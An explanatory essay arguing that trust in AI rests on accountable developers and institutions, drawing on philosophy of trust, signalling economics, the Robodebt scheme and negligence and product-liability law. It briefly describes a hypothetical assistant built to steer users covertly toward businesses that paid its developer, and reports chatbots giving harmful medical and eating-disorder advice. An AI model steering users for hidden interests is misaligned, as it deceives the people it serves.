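# Why trust in AI depends on people and institutions that answer for it: liability, supply chains and redress

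## What it means to trust an AI system, and who is being trusted

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is studied in philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. Researchers examine what people depend on when an AI system advises them, acts for them or decides something about them, and when they have good reason to depend on it. Much of this research looks at how accurate the system is, whether it resists attack and whether it works equally well for different groups. Other research looks at the people around the system. On this view, trust in AI has to rest partly on people and institutions that others can hold to account, because an AI system that harms someone cannot pay compensation, apologise, lose a licence or go to prison. The company that built it can pay and apologise, and its managers can lose their jobs and occasionally go to prison. How ready these people and institutions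 are to answer for harm is some evidence of whose interests they serve. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two research conferences on AI and society, describes a shift from treating trustworthiness as a property of a single system to treating it as embedded in institutions.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

A person relies on something when she acts on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. She can rely on an alarm clock to ring at seven without considering its attitude towards her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added, but they disagree about what the addition is. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that people can feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when they were merely relying on something, as with a clock that doesn't ring.

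Baier proposed that the missing element was goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) compares her view with Russell Hardin's. Hardin thought that trusting someone means believing that their interests include your own. On his view, a trustworthy person may act out of self-interest, because she wants the relationship to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

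The same doubt applies to a company that treats its customers well only because lawsuits are expensive. It may be dependable for as long as they stay expensive, but its good behaviour under that threat does not show whether it is trustworthy.

Trust can be defined as the willingness to depend on someone under uncertainty, in the belief that they are able and suitably motivated. This definition leaves the dispute about motives open. Uncertainty is essential because with a guarantee there would be nothing left to trust. Beyond a certain point, the more closely one person monitors another, the less she is trusting them.

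A patient has seen the same family doctor for twenty years, knows what he is like, and trusts him. Then she needs an operation in another city and meets the surgeon for five minutes beforehand. She doesn't know what motivates this surgeon, but she goes ahead because surgeons must qualify, a professional body can strike them off, and the hospital has to obey the law. Some philosophers call her attitude confidence, or "assured reliance" (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*). Unlike trust, which rests on beliefs about the person, confidence rests on beliefs about the outside rules that govern them. This reasoning favours assurances over trust when someone cannot form a view of the other side's motives and the two sides' interests may conflict.

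Most people relate to an AI company roughly as a patient relates to a surgeon. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) makes the comparison with physicians and pilots and concludes that the institution is part of what people trust. He defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. That is closer to confidence, as the term is used above.

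### The assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues ask when users have good reason to trust an "advanced AI assistant", a system that plans and carries out tasks for them, such as organising a party and paying for the venue. They distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, the company or person that builds it. Trust in either can take two forms. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant or developer has the skill to do what people expect of it. Alignment trust is the belief that its aims fit the user's values and interests.

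Each combination can fail separately. An assistant can be incompetent at managing someone's savings yet give advice that sounds authoritative, and a user who relies on it because they lack expertise will have trouble noticing. An assistant can also be misaligned by accident. The paper's example is a medical assistant that has learned from a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms. A developer can lack the competence to show that its product is safe, a problem that the literature neglects, according to the paper.

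In the fourth and most telling failure, a user believes that her assistant books holidays the way a well-informed friend would, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment. The assistant is competent and does exactly what its developer wants, so better engineering would only make it better at steering her towards the businesses that paid. The fault lies with the developer, and users seldom know what a developer has designed its product to optimise.

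The paper calls for evidence at three levels and explains why the first two are not enough. At the level of design, developers can do safety research, test the system thoroughly and avoid features that lead people to trust it too much. But large models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and nobody can test every use in advance. At the level of organisational practice, a company can publish principles, set up internal review, make its testers independent of the people building the product, and monitor what happens after release. But the company is then judging itself, under commercial pressure and with some legitimate reasons for secrecy. It often faces little penalty for breaking a published commitment, while signing one can improve its reputation at once. The third level is therefore third-party governance, in which regulators, auditors, standards bodies and professional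 associations can check whether the internal controls work, hold companies to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Under this framework, even evidence at all three levels is a signal of trustworthiness that falls short of "full proof", because systems with this much autonomy always leave some uncertainty. The framework does not specify how much evaluation is enough. It also does not rank the signals, although some ought to count for more than others. Any company can publish a charter, so stronger evidence would be an act that only a well-meaning company would find worthwhile, which economists call a costly signal. Its authors all worked at Google when they wrote it, so their employer is one of the companies in question, though the framework hardly favors Google, since it does not rely on a developer's word for its own good practice.

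In 2024 they could still describe such assistants as speculative. Two years later DeBardeleben was writing about AI agents taking on operational work in scientific computing, where they change settings and submit jobs. AI agents are systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little instruction.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting an AI assistant. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson puts this most bluntly in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), where she gives two separate arguments that no one should trust AI.

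The first is that trust is a relationship between peers, and people are not the peers of a set of software techniques. This seems too strict, since a small child trusts a parent. A more common argument reaches the same conclusion without requiring trust to be between peers. It holds that an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person trusting it, and that AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they have none of these. On this argument, they cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in order to oppose it in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual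 nonsense".

Bryson's second argument is practical and stronger than her first. She argues that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people answer for it. They can log what code they wrote, when and why, which data they used and how they tested the result. If the system does damage, courts can then hold the people behind it responsible. She thinks this is possible even for complicated AI, because banks and governments consist of people whose brains are far harder to understand than any software, and societies have held such institutions to account for centuries by making them keep records. She would make software companies liable unless they can prove that they took due care. Above all, she wants to avoid legal personhood for AI, which would create "the ultimate shell company", a body that absorbs the blame and has nothing to lose.

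One reply is that trust in AI is derived, meaning that to trust a system is to trust the people who designed, tested or vouched for it. Manzini and colleagues report that several philosophers hold this view. Bryson could accept nearly all of it, because it places trust in the people she wants to hold accountable.

Manzini and her co-authors reply that reliance in the strict sense needs something close to law-like regularity, which AI systems lack because they are opaque, they learn, and they sometimes depart from what their developers intended. They treat uncertainty as a mark of trust, so the concept can apply without any pretence that the machine has motives. But uncertainty is only a condition of trust. A sailor is uncertain about the weather and does not thereby trust it. Trust also requires a belief about motives, which uncertainty does not provide. The argument does weaken Bryson's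 premise that people can know how likely a system is to perform its assigned task "and only that task". That premise may hold for a narrow tool, but it is hard to maintain for an assistant that can browse, write code and spend money. When people cannot know this about a system, those behind it have more to answer for.

Zanotti and his co-authors defend a separate notion of trust for machines. It shares a core with trust between people: the system must be reliable, reliability alone is not enough, and the person depending on it is vulnerable. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which can match or beat specialists in testing and still do markedly worse on dark skin if the developers trained it on too few images of dark skin. Reliability does not capture what went wrong there, but the failure came from a choice the developers made about data, so the example still leads back to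 people.

Whatever philosophers decide, ordinary users talk and act as if they trust AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, cites a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". It also reports that people using AI assistance in a simulated drone-strike task felt less responsible for their decisions than people working without it. The reviewers warn that talk of trustworthy machines may draw attention away from the responsibilities of developers.

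"Trust in AI" can be shorthand for reliance on a system together with trust or confidence in the people who answer for it. Bryson and the defenders of derived trust could both accept that usage, so the dispute over the word matters less than it first seems.

### People who never chose the system

Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are subject to AI, rather than users who pick an assistant and can drop it. Banks use AI to check their credit and employers use it to screen their job applications, often without their knowledge. They cannot examine each system, and because they never adopted it, their distrust does not lead to lost sales that might push a company to improve.

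The two authors argue that such people can trust "AI-as-an-institution", which includes the organisations making and using AI, the rules that govern them, and the resources for enforcing those rules. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they identify three parts of any institution that need to be seen working. The first is shared symbols, such as the white coat that marks out a doctor. The second is norms, which lose their legitimacy if nobody punishes those who break them. The third is people who have real power over others and are themselves subject to checks. The authors judged AI in 2021 to be weak on all three. Companies had issued plenty of ethical principles, but an ordinary citizen could not have said who had the power to punish a company for breaking them.

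As a remedy, Knowles and Richards propose documentation that outside auditors can read, and auditors with the authority to act on what they find. Their account also implies, contrary to a good deal of computer science, that explaining to the public how a model works does nothing for public trust and may even erode it, by hinting that citizens have to do the checking themselves. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether making systems interpretable raises trust, which is consistent with Knowles and Richards's view but does not establish it. Knowles and Richards do not test their theoretical model on anyone.

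Knowles and Richards want their model to promote trust, but trust depends on what people see, so a regulator could win it by publicising a few showy penalties while most systems went unexamined. They only partly close this gap by insisting on genuine audits and warning that a profusion of self-issued certificates damages trust. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) adds that people trust combinations of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. But people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination, sometimes by the institutions that ought to protect them, may rationally go on distrusting a system that complies with every formal principle.

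### A wrong benefits decision

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated data from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. The method was unlawful, and it led the government to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of debts they did not owe, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some went without food and some died by suicide. Officials twice pursued one Sydney woman, Katherine Prygodicz, for more than A$14,000 before she launched a class action, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Neither outlet calls the scheme AI, but it shows the difference between four ideas that people often confuse.

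*Responsibility* concerns whose decisions and duties the harm traces back to. Here that means the officials and ministers who set up the scheme and kept it going, not the software.

*Accountability* is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, put the government in that position. Some writers leave consequences out of the definition. Virginia Dignum, quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), describes accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to those one deals with. A machine might one day meet that definition by producing a good explanation, but the first definition also requires someone who can face consequences.

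*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or, in criminal cases, to be punished for it. The government first settled the class actions in 2021, but that settlement did not reflect information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved an additional settlement of A$548.5 million. A legal claim may settle for too little if no inquiry has forced out the facts.

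*Redress* is whatever puts the wrong right for the person harmed, whether a correction, an explanation, an apology or compensation. People who have died cannot receive it. About 125,000 people share A$475 million from the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. Payment is due by the end of 2026, some seven years after the scheme stopped.

These four can fall to different people. The Commonwealth is paying the settlement with taxpayers' money, and the people who made the decisions pay none of it. If the benefits office had bought an AI model from an outside firm, the office would have been the deployer, the party that puts a system to use, and it and the developer could have blamed each other. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

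DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for the underlying pattern, in which an AI system selects the action but the consequences fall on people and institutions. He partly agrees with the objection that this is nothing new, since regulators already deal with the manufacturer and the airline rather than the autopilot. But a pilot knows while flying that a reckless choice could end her career, and software has no career to lose. The law can affect what software does only through what a company decides beforehand, such as how much access to grant, which actions need a person's approval and what records to keep. Liability prevents harm only if it changes those decisions.

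### The central claim in steps

The argument that trust in AI depends on people who answer for it has eight steps, most of which could fail independently of the others.

1. People who use an AI system, or live with its decisions, mostly cannot check it for themselves. Its track record gives them some grounds for reliance and leaves real uncertainty.
2. The system bears no consequences of its own. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but it has no money, career or reputation to protect.
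3. Assurance beyond the track record must therefore come partly from people and institutions that others can call to account.
4. In practice, injured people, courts and regulators can find those parties and get an explanation, a remedy or a penalty out of them. This fails if the law gives the injured no claim, if nobody can tell which company did what, or if the company that owes the money does not have it.
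5. The prospect of having to answer changes what companies do before any harm occurs. It will not if the penalties are small beside the profits, or if outside checks are too weak to catch anyone.
6. A company that accepts this exposure when it could have avoided it gives evidence of its value alignment, provided that a careless or indifferent company would have found the same step too expensive. Obedience to a legal duty shows much less, for the reason that the employer's good manners showed little.
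7. Somebody remains answerable even when an AI agent takes thousands of actions that no person chose.
8. Trust in an AI system should therefore rest partly on the accountability of the people and institutions behind it, and their readiness to answer for harm is evidence, short of proof, of whose interests they serve.

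## How accepting liability can show what a company values

People who trust someone expect integrity as well as skill, and Manzini and colleagues count an inclination to take responsibility for one's actions as part of integrity. A company can show that inclination by agreeing in advance to pay for harm. Economists have found that whether such an agreement is convincing depends on which companies would find it too expensive.

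### Spence's job applicants

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one 1. In this model, education takes money and effort but makes nobody more productive. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the productive worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

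Reaching that level raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive worker *y\** and the productive worker *y\*/2*, so only the productive worker gains by reaching it when *y\** is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that everyone with the qualification is productive. If he asks for less than 1, everybody qualifies, and if he asks for more than 2, nobody does.

A signal separates more able people from less able ones only if it is easier for the more able to acquire. Spence adds a caveat that matters a good deal for AI companies. How easy a qualification is to acquire may depend on one ability and not on another, so it can be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

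### A promise to pay for harm

In the AI version of this example, the applicants are two developers, one careful and one careless, and the qualification is a promise to compensate anyone their product harms. Customers cannot tell the developers apart. *D* is the size of the harm if something goes wrong, and *p* is the probability of that harm. *B* is the extra profit a developer makes when customers trust it to be careful.

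On average the promise costs the careful developer *p*(careful) × *D*. It is worth making if that comes to less than *B*. The careless developer will stay away if *B* is less than its own expected cost, *p*(careless) × *D*. The promise separates the two when both conditions hold:

*p*(careful) × *D* < *B* < *p*(careless) × *D*

This is Spence's condition with expected payouts in place of the cost of education. Spence had to assume that education costs productive workers less. If the possible harm is the same size for both developers, we don't have to assume that a promise to pay for it costs the careful developer less, because the careless one will have more accidents to pay for.

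Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, a careless one has a 10% chance, and being trusted is worth $5 million. Accepting liability has an expected cost of $1 million for the careful developer and $10 million for the careless one, so only the careful developer promises to accept it. The table shows how this result changes with the terms.

| Terms of the promise | Gain from being trusted | Careful developer's expected cost | Careless developer's expected cost | Who promises |
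|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full $100m | $5m | $1m | $10m | Careful only |
| Liability capped at $60m | $5m | $0.6m | $6m | Careful only |
| Liability capped at $20m | $5m | $0.2m | $2m | Both |
| Full $100m, but only one claim in four succeeds | $5m | $0.25m | $2.5m | Both |
| Pays the full $100m | $12m | $1m | $10m | Both |
| Pays the full $100m | $0.5m | $1m | $10m | Neither |

A promise to accept liability can still be a useful signal if the liability is capped, but with these numbers the cap has to be above $50 million. At $50 million, the careless developer's expected cost equals the $5 million it would gain from making the promise. Under a lower cap, both developers make the promise and customers learn nothing from it. A developer with only $20 million in assets has in effect a $20 million cap, whatever the terms of its contract. Obstacles to suing also reduce what a careless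 developer expects to pay, so customers may learn nothing from a generous promise if the claims process defeats most claimants.

In the fifth row, customers come to value trustworthy AI much more, so the careless developer will accept $10 million of expected claims to gain $12 million. A promise that used to help customers tell the developers apart can then stop being useful for this, even though its wording hasn't changed.

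Spence modelled job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. A large AI developer, by contrast, sells to the same customers for years, so the fear of being caught may keep its signals honest even when the payouts alone would not. Reputation gives less reason to trust a start-up that may not exist when the claims arrive.

### Words that anyone can use

Most of what AI companies publish about their good intentions costs them less than a promise to pay for harm. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats anything visible that a developer does or publishes as a possible signal of whether its technology will benefit society. Ethics principles are her clearest example of a weak signal. The employees who wrote them may be sincere, but the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because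 its conduct depends on pressures they don't change.

She illustrates the difference with animals. A Thomson's gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle would struggle to fake the leap. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, which harmless frogs copy. Where faking is possible, a burden on the sender can keep a signal honest, provided that honest senders can still bear it.

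Some statements are hard to fake because others can check them later. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) contrasts a diamond seller who states the weight of a stone with a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A third party can weigh the diamond, but the doctor's claim is hard to check, mainly because it is so vague. Similarly, "We put safety first" is harder to check than "We tested this model for 2,000 hours before release and will show an auditor the logs."

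Grossman shows that when a seller can make checkable statements at no cost and cannot lie, buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have put seven and charged more. If there is no label, she concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number, even if he has no competitors.

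Real customers are less suspicious than Grossman's buyer, who would assume the worst about every missing number. Rosenstock observes that technology companies routinely publicise the measures on which a product does well and omit related ones on which it does badly, and that most people regard this as ordinary business. Grossman's buyer can assume the worst only because she knows that the seller has counted the apples. An AI developer may not know how often its system will fail in uses it never tested, so a figure may be missing because it is bad or because the developer does not have it, and neither reason is reassuring.

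### What a warranty or a refusal shows

Safety is often too complicated to describe in a way that others can check. Grossman proposes a warranty against something buyers can observe. A car buyer cannot judge how well the manufacturer built the engine, but she can tell when it breaks down. Similarly, a lawyer who offers to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss tells a client more than he could by explaining all his old cases.

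Suppose a product is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and $200 if it fails. A full warranty pays her $800 on failure, which leaves her equally well off either way, so she doesn't need to know how likely failure is. Grossman's single seller could always offer this warranty at the highest price she would accept. If he offers a smaller warranty, he must expect to earn more from it. The buyer dislikes risk, and the full warranty already gives her no more than she would get by not buying, so his extra profit has to come at her expense, and she refuses to buy.

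In this model good and bad sellers all end up offering the full warranty, so the warranty reveals nothing about quality. This is consistent with the signalling story because *B* is large. Grossman's seller loses the whole sale if he refuses to offer the warranty, so being trusted is worth enough to cover even a bad seller's claims. A full promise is a good sign about a company when careless rivals can survive without making one, but once nobody can sell without the promise, only a refusal is informative.

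Both explanations depend on courts. In *Warranties*, a survey of the economic theory, Wehrt (1998) points out that low-quality manufacturers can easily imitate advertising when the law does not punish false claims, while a warranty is credible because the legal system enforces it. He also says real warranties fall far short of Grossman's ideal, since many last one year on goods that last ten, and they often exclude commercial use, rough handling or skipped maintenance.

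A manufacturer with nothing to hide may still set these limits. Wehrt attributes to George Priest the rival theory that a warranty divides the work of preventing failure between maker and user, covering what the maker controls and excluding what the user controls. Wehrt notes that parts sealed deep inside a product, where the owner cannot interfere with them, often have longer warranties than the other parts.

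The same theory can help us interpret an AI company's terms. A careful developer could reasonably exclude harm from a customer who retrained the model or switched off its safeguards. Excluding failures that only the developer could have prevented is harder to explain innocently. The details matter because of Goodhart's law, which Rosenstock applies to signals and which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people reward it. If customers start to favour developers that accept liability, some developers will look for wording that appears to accept it but commits them to paying very little.

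Customers can also undermine the signal by underestimating how often products fail. Wehrt works through a case in which they believe products fail a third as often as they do. A warranty that costs the maker $9 to honour then looks worth $3 to them, so they buy the cheaper product without one. The careless manufacturer wins the market, and customers never find out what they could have learned from the other firm's warranty.

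### When the law makes every company pay

Liability can show what a company values, change how it behaves and repair the harm it does. People who argue for liability often conflate these effects, but a rule that is good for one can be bad for the others.

A purely voluntary system shows customers which developers are careful, but it leaves redress weakest where people need it most. If the two developers can choose whether to promise to accept liability, only the careful one does. The careless developer's victims, who are likely to be more numerous, get nothing. Some of them may never have been its customers, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI, so they would have had no chance to choose the careful developer instead.

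If the law instead makes both developers liable for the full $100 million, the careless developer's victims have a claim. That developer also has a reason to take more care, since cutting its risk from 10% to 1% would save it $9 million in expected claims. But customers lose most of the information about which developer is more careful, because both must now accept the same liability.

A company can still show what it values by going beyond the duty, for instance by waiving a legal cap on damages. The careless developer may also leave the market if its business cannot cover $10 million of expected claims, in which case staying is mildly good evidence about a developer.

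A product's price can also show how safe it is. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models a single seller under strict liability, which means that it owes compensation even if nobody proves it was careless. Safer products cost more to make, and customers cannot see how safe a product is before using it. Suppose that reducing the chance of injury by one percentage point adds $2 to the cost of each unit. If the seller owes $1,000 for each injury, the extra safety saves it $10 a unit in claims. In that case, a seller with a safe product can show that it is safe by charging less than it would if customers could observe the safety directly. A seller with a dangerous product would lose money by copying the low price, because more buyers would mean more potential claimants.

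If the seller owes only $100 for each injury, the extra safety saves $1 in claims and still costs $2. Dangerous products are then cheaper to sell, and a safe seller has to charge a high price to show that its product is safe. When the saving equals the cost, customers can't learn anything about safety from the price. So even under a duty that applies to every seller, the share of the loss that the law puts on the seller determines how much customers can infer from a price and whether a low one is a good or bad sign. The model assumes that the seller cannot go bankrupt, which is a large assumption for a young company with a widely used AI product.

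Daughety and Reinganum also find that a seller facing substantial liability may want the government to set a minimum safety standard. The possibility of very dangerous products forces makers of safe ones to cut their prices further to stand out, and a standard removes that burden. An AI company that lobbies for safety regulation may therefore be sincere, or it may want to avoid the expense of proving that it is safe.

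### From paying to sharing someone's values

Suppose the voluntary promise works as intended, and only the developer with the 1% risk makes it. Customers then learn that its product is unlikely to hurt them, but not why. A developer that cares only about profit will make the promise whenever expected claims are less than *B*. A well-meaning developer that sells medical advice may refuse, because even excellent work in that field might leave an 8% chance of a $100 million harm. Its expected claims would then be $8 million, and the promise would lose money.

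Values do affect the decision, though, if a company minds about the people it harms. A small extension of the model shows how. Let *a* be the weight the company gives to each dollar of harm that nobody compensates, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for a company that minds as much as the victim does. Without a promise, the company expects uncompensated harm that weighs on it as *a* × *p* × *D*. With a promise it pays *p* × *D*, but the victims are made whole and that weight disappears. The net cost of promising is the difference:

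(1 − *a*) × *p* × *D*

The company promises if the net cost is less than *B*. At a risk of 8%, a company indifferent to victims faces a net cost of $8 million and refuses, while one that gives victims half the weight it gives itself faces a net cost of $4 million and accepts.

A customer who sees the promise can therefore rule out a company that is both risky and indifferent, but she cannot tell whether the company is safe and cares only about profit or is riskier and cares about her. The calculation also assumes that money can fully compensate a victim, which it cannot do when the victim dies.

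On Russell Hardin's account of trust, known as encapsulated interest, a company that is safe only for selfish reasons can still be trustworthy, because a trustworthy party may act out of self-interest. A developer that must pay for all of a customer's loss has its own financial reason to prevent that loss. On this view, trust doesn't require the developer to like the customer as well.

This is a good reply, but only for the harms the liability covers. A developer that covers customers' financial losses has a strong reason to get their tax calculations right, but no new reason to worry about what its chatbot does to lonely teenagers. Spence's caveat about qualifications applies here, since care about one kind of harm may be weak evidence of care in general. It could even lead a company to neglect other things. *Liability's Blind Spot*, a law review article on AI in healthcare, suggests that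 patients may suspect a system of putting its makers' protection from lawsuits ahead of the best treatment, much as doctors put their own protection first when they practise defensive medicine.

Accepting liability also doesn't show how long a company will stand by its customers. Hardin's trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, whereas a company bound by a contract may be waiting for a chance to rewrite it. If the company drops its promise as soon as claims begin to arrive, it counted the customer's interests among its own only while doing so cost little.

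Rosenstock doubts that Hardin's account suits signalling at all, because outsiders cannot observe what motivates someone. She prefers the philosopher Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as expected. Rosenstock's objection seems too strong for contracts, because a lawyer can read a company's terms and see which losses it must bear. Accepting liability is therefore fairly direct evidence of trustworthiness in Hardin's sense, but much weaker evidence of the responsiveness Jones describes or the goodwill that Annette Baier thought essential. A company would give better evidence of those by doing something no contract or court requires, such as compensating people whose losses the promise does not cover, although it might do that for the publicity.

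### Whether accountability makes people trust AI

Customers have to notice a signal before it can affect their trust. *Liability's Blind Spot* argues that liability cannot create trust, because it can at best make a product more trustworthy, while trust is a state of the patient's mind. It compares the patient to a passenger getting into a car she knows is defective, who would hardly feel better knowing that somebody would be liable for a crash. The distinction is sound, but the example favors the article's conclusion because the passenger already knows about the defect. A promise to pay could be informative if she did not know whether the car was safe, which is the usual position of someone using an AI system. The article also argues, plausibly but without data on how patients respond, that talk of rights and lawsuits can signal distrust and draw attention to failures.

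The largest body of survey evidence suggests the opposite. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The share was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones.

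In the full results of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 82% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it was clear who was accountable when something went wrong. Nearly every other safeguard on the list had similar support, with 86% for the right to keep one's data out of the system and 84% each for monitoring of accuracy, staff training, human intervention and legal rules. Only assurance by an independent third party was clearly lower, at 74%. These answers suggest that people like safeguards, but they are poor evidence that accountability does more than other safeguards, or that it would change what anyone does. The question also did not mention compensation, and a company can name the person accountable for a system without paying anybody.

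The same survey found a strong correlation (0.67, where 1 is perfect) between trusting AI and thinking that the rules governing it are adequate. Good rules might produce trust, or people who feel positive about AI may assume that someone is overseeing it. The measures also overlap, because one of the four statements about the rules was that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it.

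Knowledge of the law can explain little of this, because 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, which is subject to the European Union's comprehensive AI Act, only 5% knew of one. Most of those who thought the rules adequate therefore cannot have been basing their judgment on the rules themselves.

Even proof that trust had risen would not show that the trust was deserved. Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when it is well founded given the evidence a person has, and they distinguish this from trust in something that really is trustworthy. Suppose a customer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If only careful developers promise full compensation, a promise should raise her estimate that this one is careful from 50% to 100%. If 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones promise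 it, her estimate should rise to 75%. If all developers, careful or careless, promise it because their liability is capped at $20 million, her estimate should stay at 50%. If the capped promise makes her trust the developer more, that increase is not justified.

An experiment could test this by randomly showing people a full promise, a capped promise or no promise for products whose real risks the researchers know. If people trusted the full promise more than the capped one, and the safer products more than the more dangerous ones, accountability would be improving their judgement. If trust rose regardless of the promise's terms or the product's safety, the experiment would show only that promises are persuasive.

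People may not draw such fine distinctions. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports survey findings that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. Such habits also affect companies' incentives. The theoretical paper *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that if even a small fraction of customers buy as if every product were very safe, profits rise for safer and less safe products alike, and companies have less reason to disclose what they know.

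## How liability rules work and what an injured person can claim

A company that promises to pay for harm chooses which people and losses the promise covers. Everyone else depends on the general law, which usually lets an injured person claim that a company was careless or that it sold a defective product. For a few very dangerous activities, the law imposes liability without proof of either. Judges and legislators developed these rules for things like car crashes, exploding bottles and dynamite, and the rules don't always fit AI well.

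Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website under its own brand, using a model that another company developed. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The chatbot tells her the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

### Proving negligence

In most English-speaking countries a negligence claim has four elements, and she has to prove all of them.

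The first is that the defendant owed her a *duty* of care. The pharmacy did, because it invited customers to ask about their medicines. Whether the developer did is less clear, because it never dealt with her. In a Florida case, Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, argued that it had no special relationship with a teenage user who died by suicide and so owed him no duty. His mother replied that the company had created a foreseeable risk, and the judge let her negligence claim proceed. A duty should be easier to establish when a deployer invites vulnerable people to use a system. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions a health nonprofit that offered a chatbot to people with eating disorders and shut it down after it advised a person with anorexia on cutting calories.

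*Breach* means that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. The wrong answer doesn't prove breach, because even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes make mistakes. The court has to look at decisions the company made months earlier, such as which drug combinations to test and how many errors to accept before release. There is no settled standard for these decisions, and the company holds the records. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), the law professor Keith Porcaro warns that under negligence law, judges and juries may have to interpret cutting-edge research before they can say what reasonable care was.

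She must also prove *causation*, which means that proper care would have prevented her injury. Suppose she can show only that the company skipped some testing that would have cut the chance of such a harm from 5% to 2%. Two in every five of these accidents would have happened even with the testing, so there is a 60% chance that skipping it caused hers. That is enough if the court requires her to show that causation is more likely than not. If the testing would have cut the risk only to 3%, the chance is 40% and she loses. Every other victim with the same evidence loses too, however cheap the testing would have been. She could still win if detailed records showed that the skipped tests included her exact question.

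Causation is harder to prove when a person's own decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, blame ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Neither point rules out ChatGPT as a cause, because a product can contribute to a death by making an existing danger worse.

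Finally, she needs *damage* of a kind that the law compensates, such as her bleeding. If the chatbot had only persuaded her to buy a more expensive drug, many courts would reject a negligence claim against a developer she had no contract with, because they are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly screens out may struggle to show any loss, since she might not have got the job anyway.

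### Proving that a product is defective

In a product liability claim, the customer has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Liability is then strict, so the company is liable even if it proves that it was careful.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. Claims of this kind seldom help people injured by software, because every copy is the same. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning, and courts may disagree about whether a one-line notice that chatbots make mistakes is adequate. The third kind is a design defect. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

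An injured person can more easily make a case about the features around a model than about the model itself. She can say that the pharmacy should have checked the chatbot's answers against a standard database of drug interactions, or passed questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist, but she can hardly say which of the model's billions of parameters should have been different.

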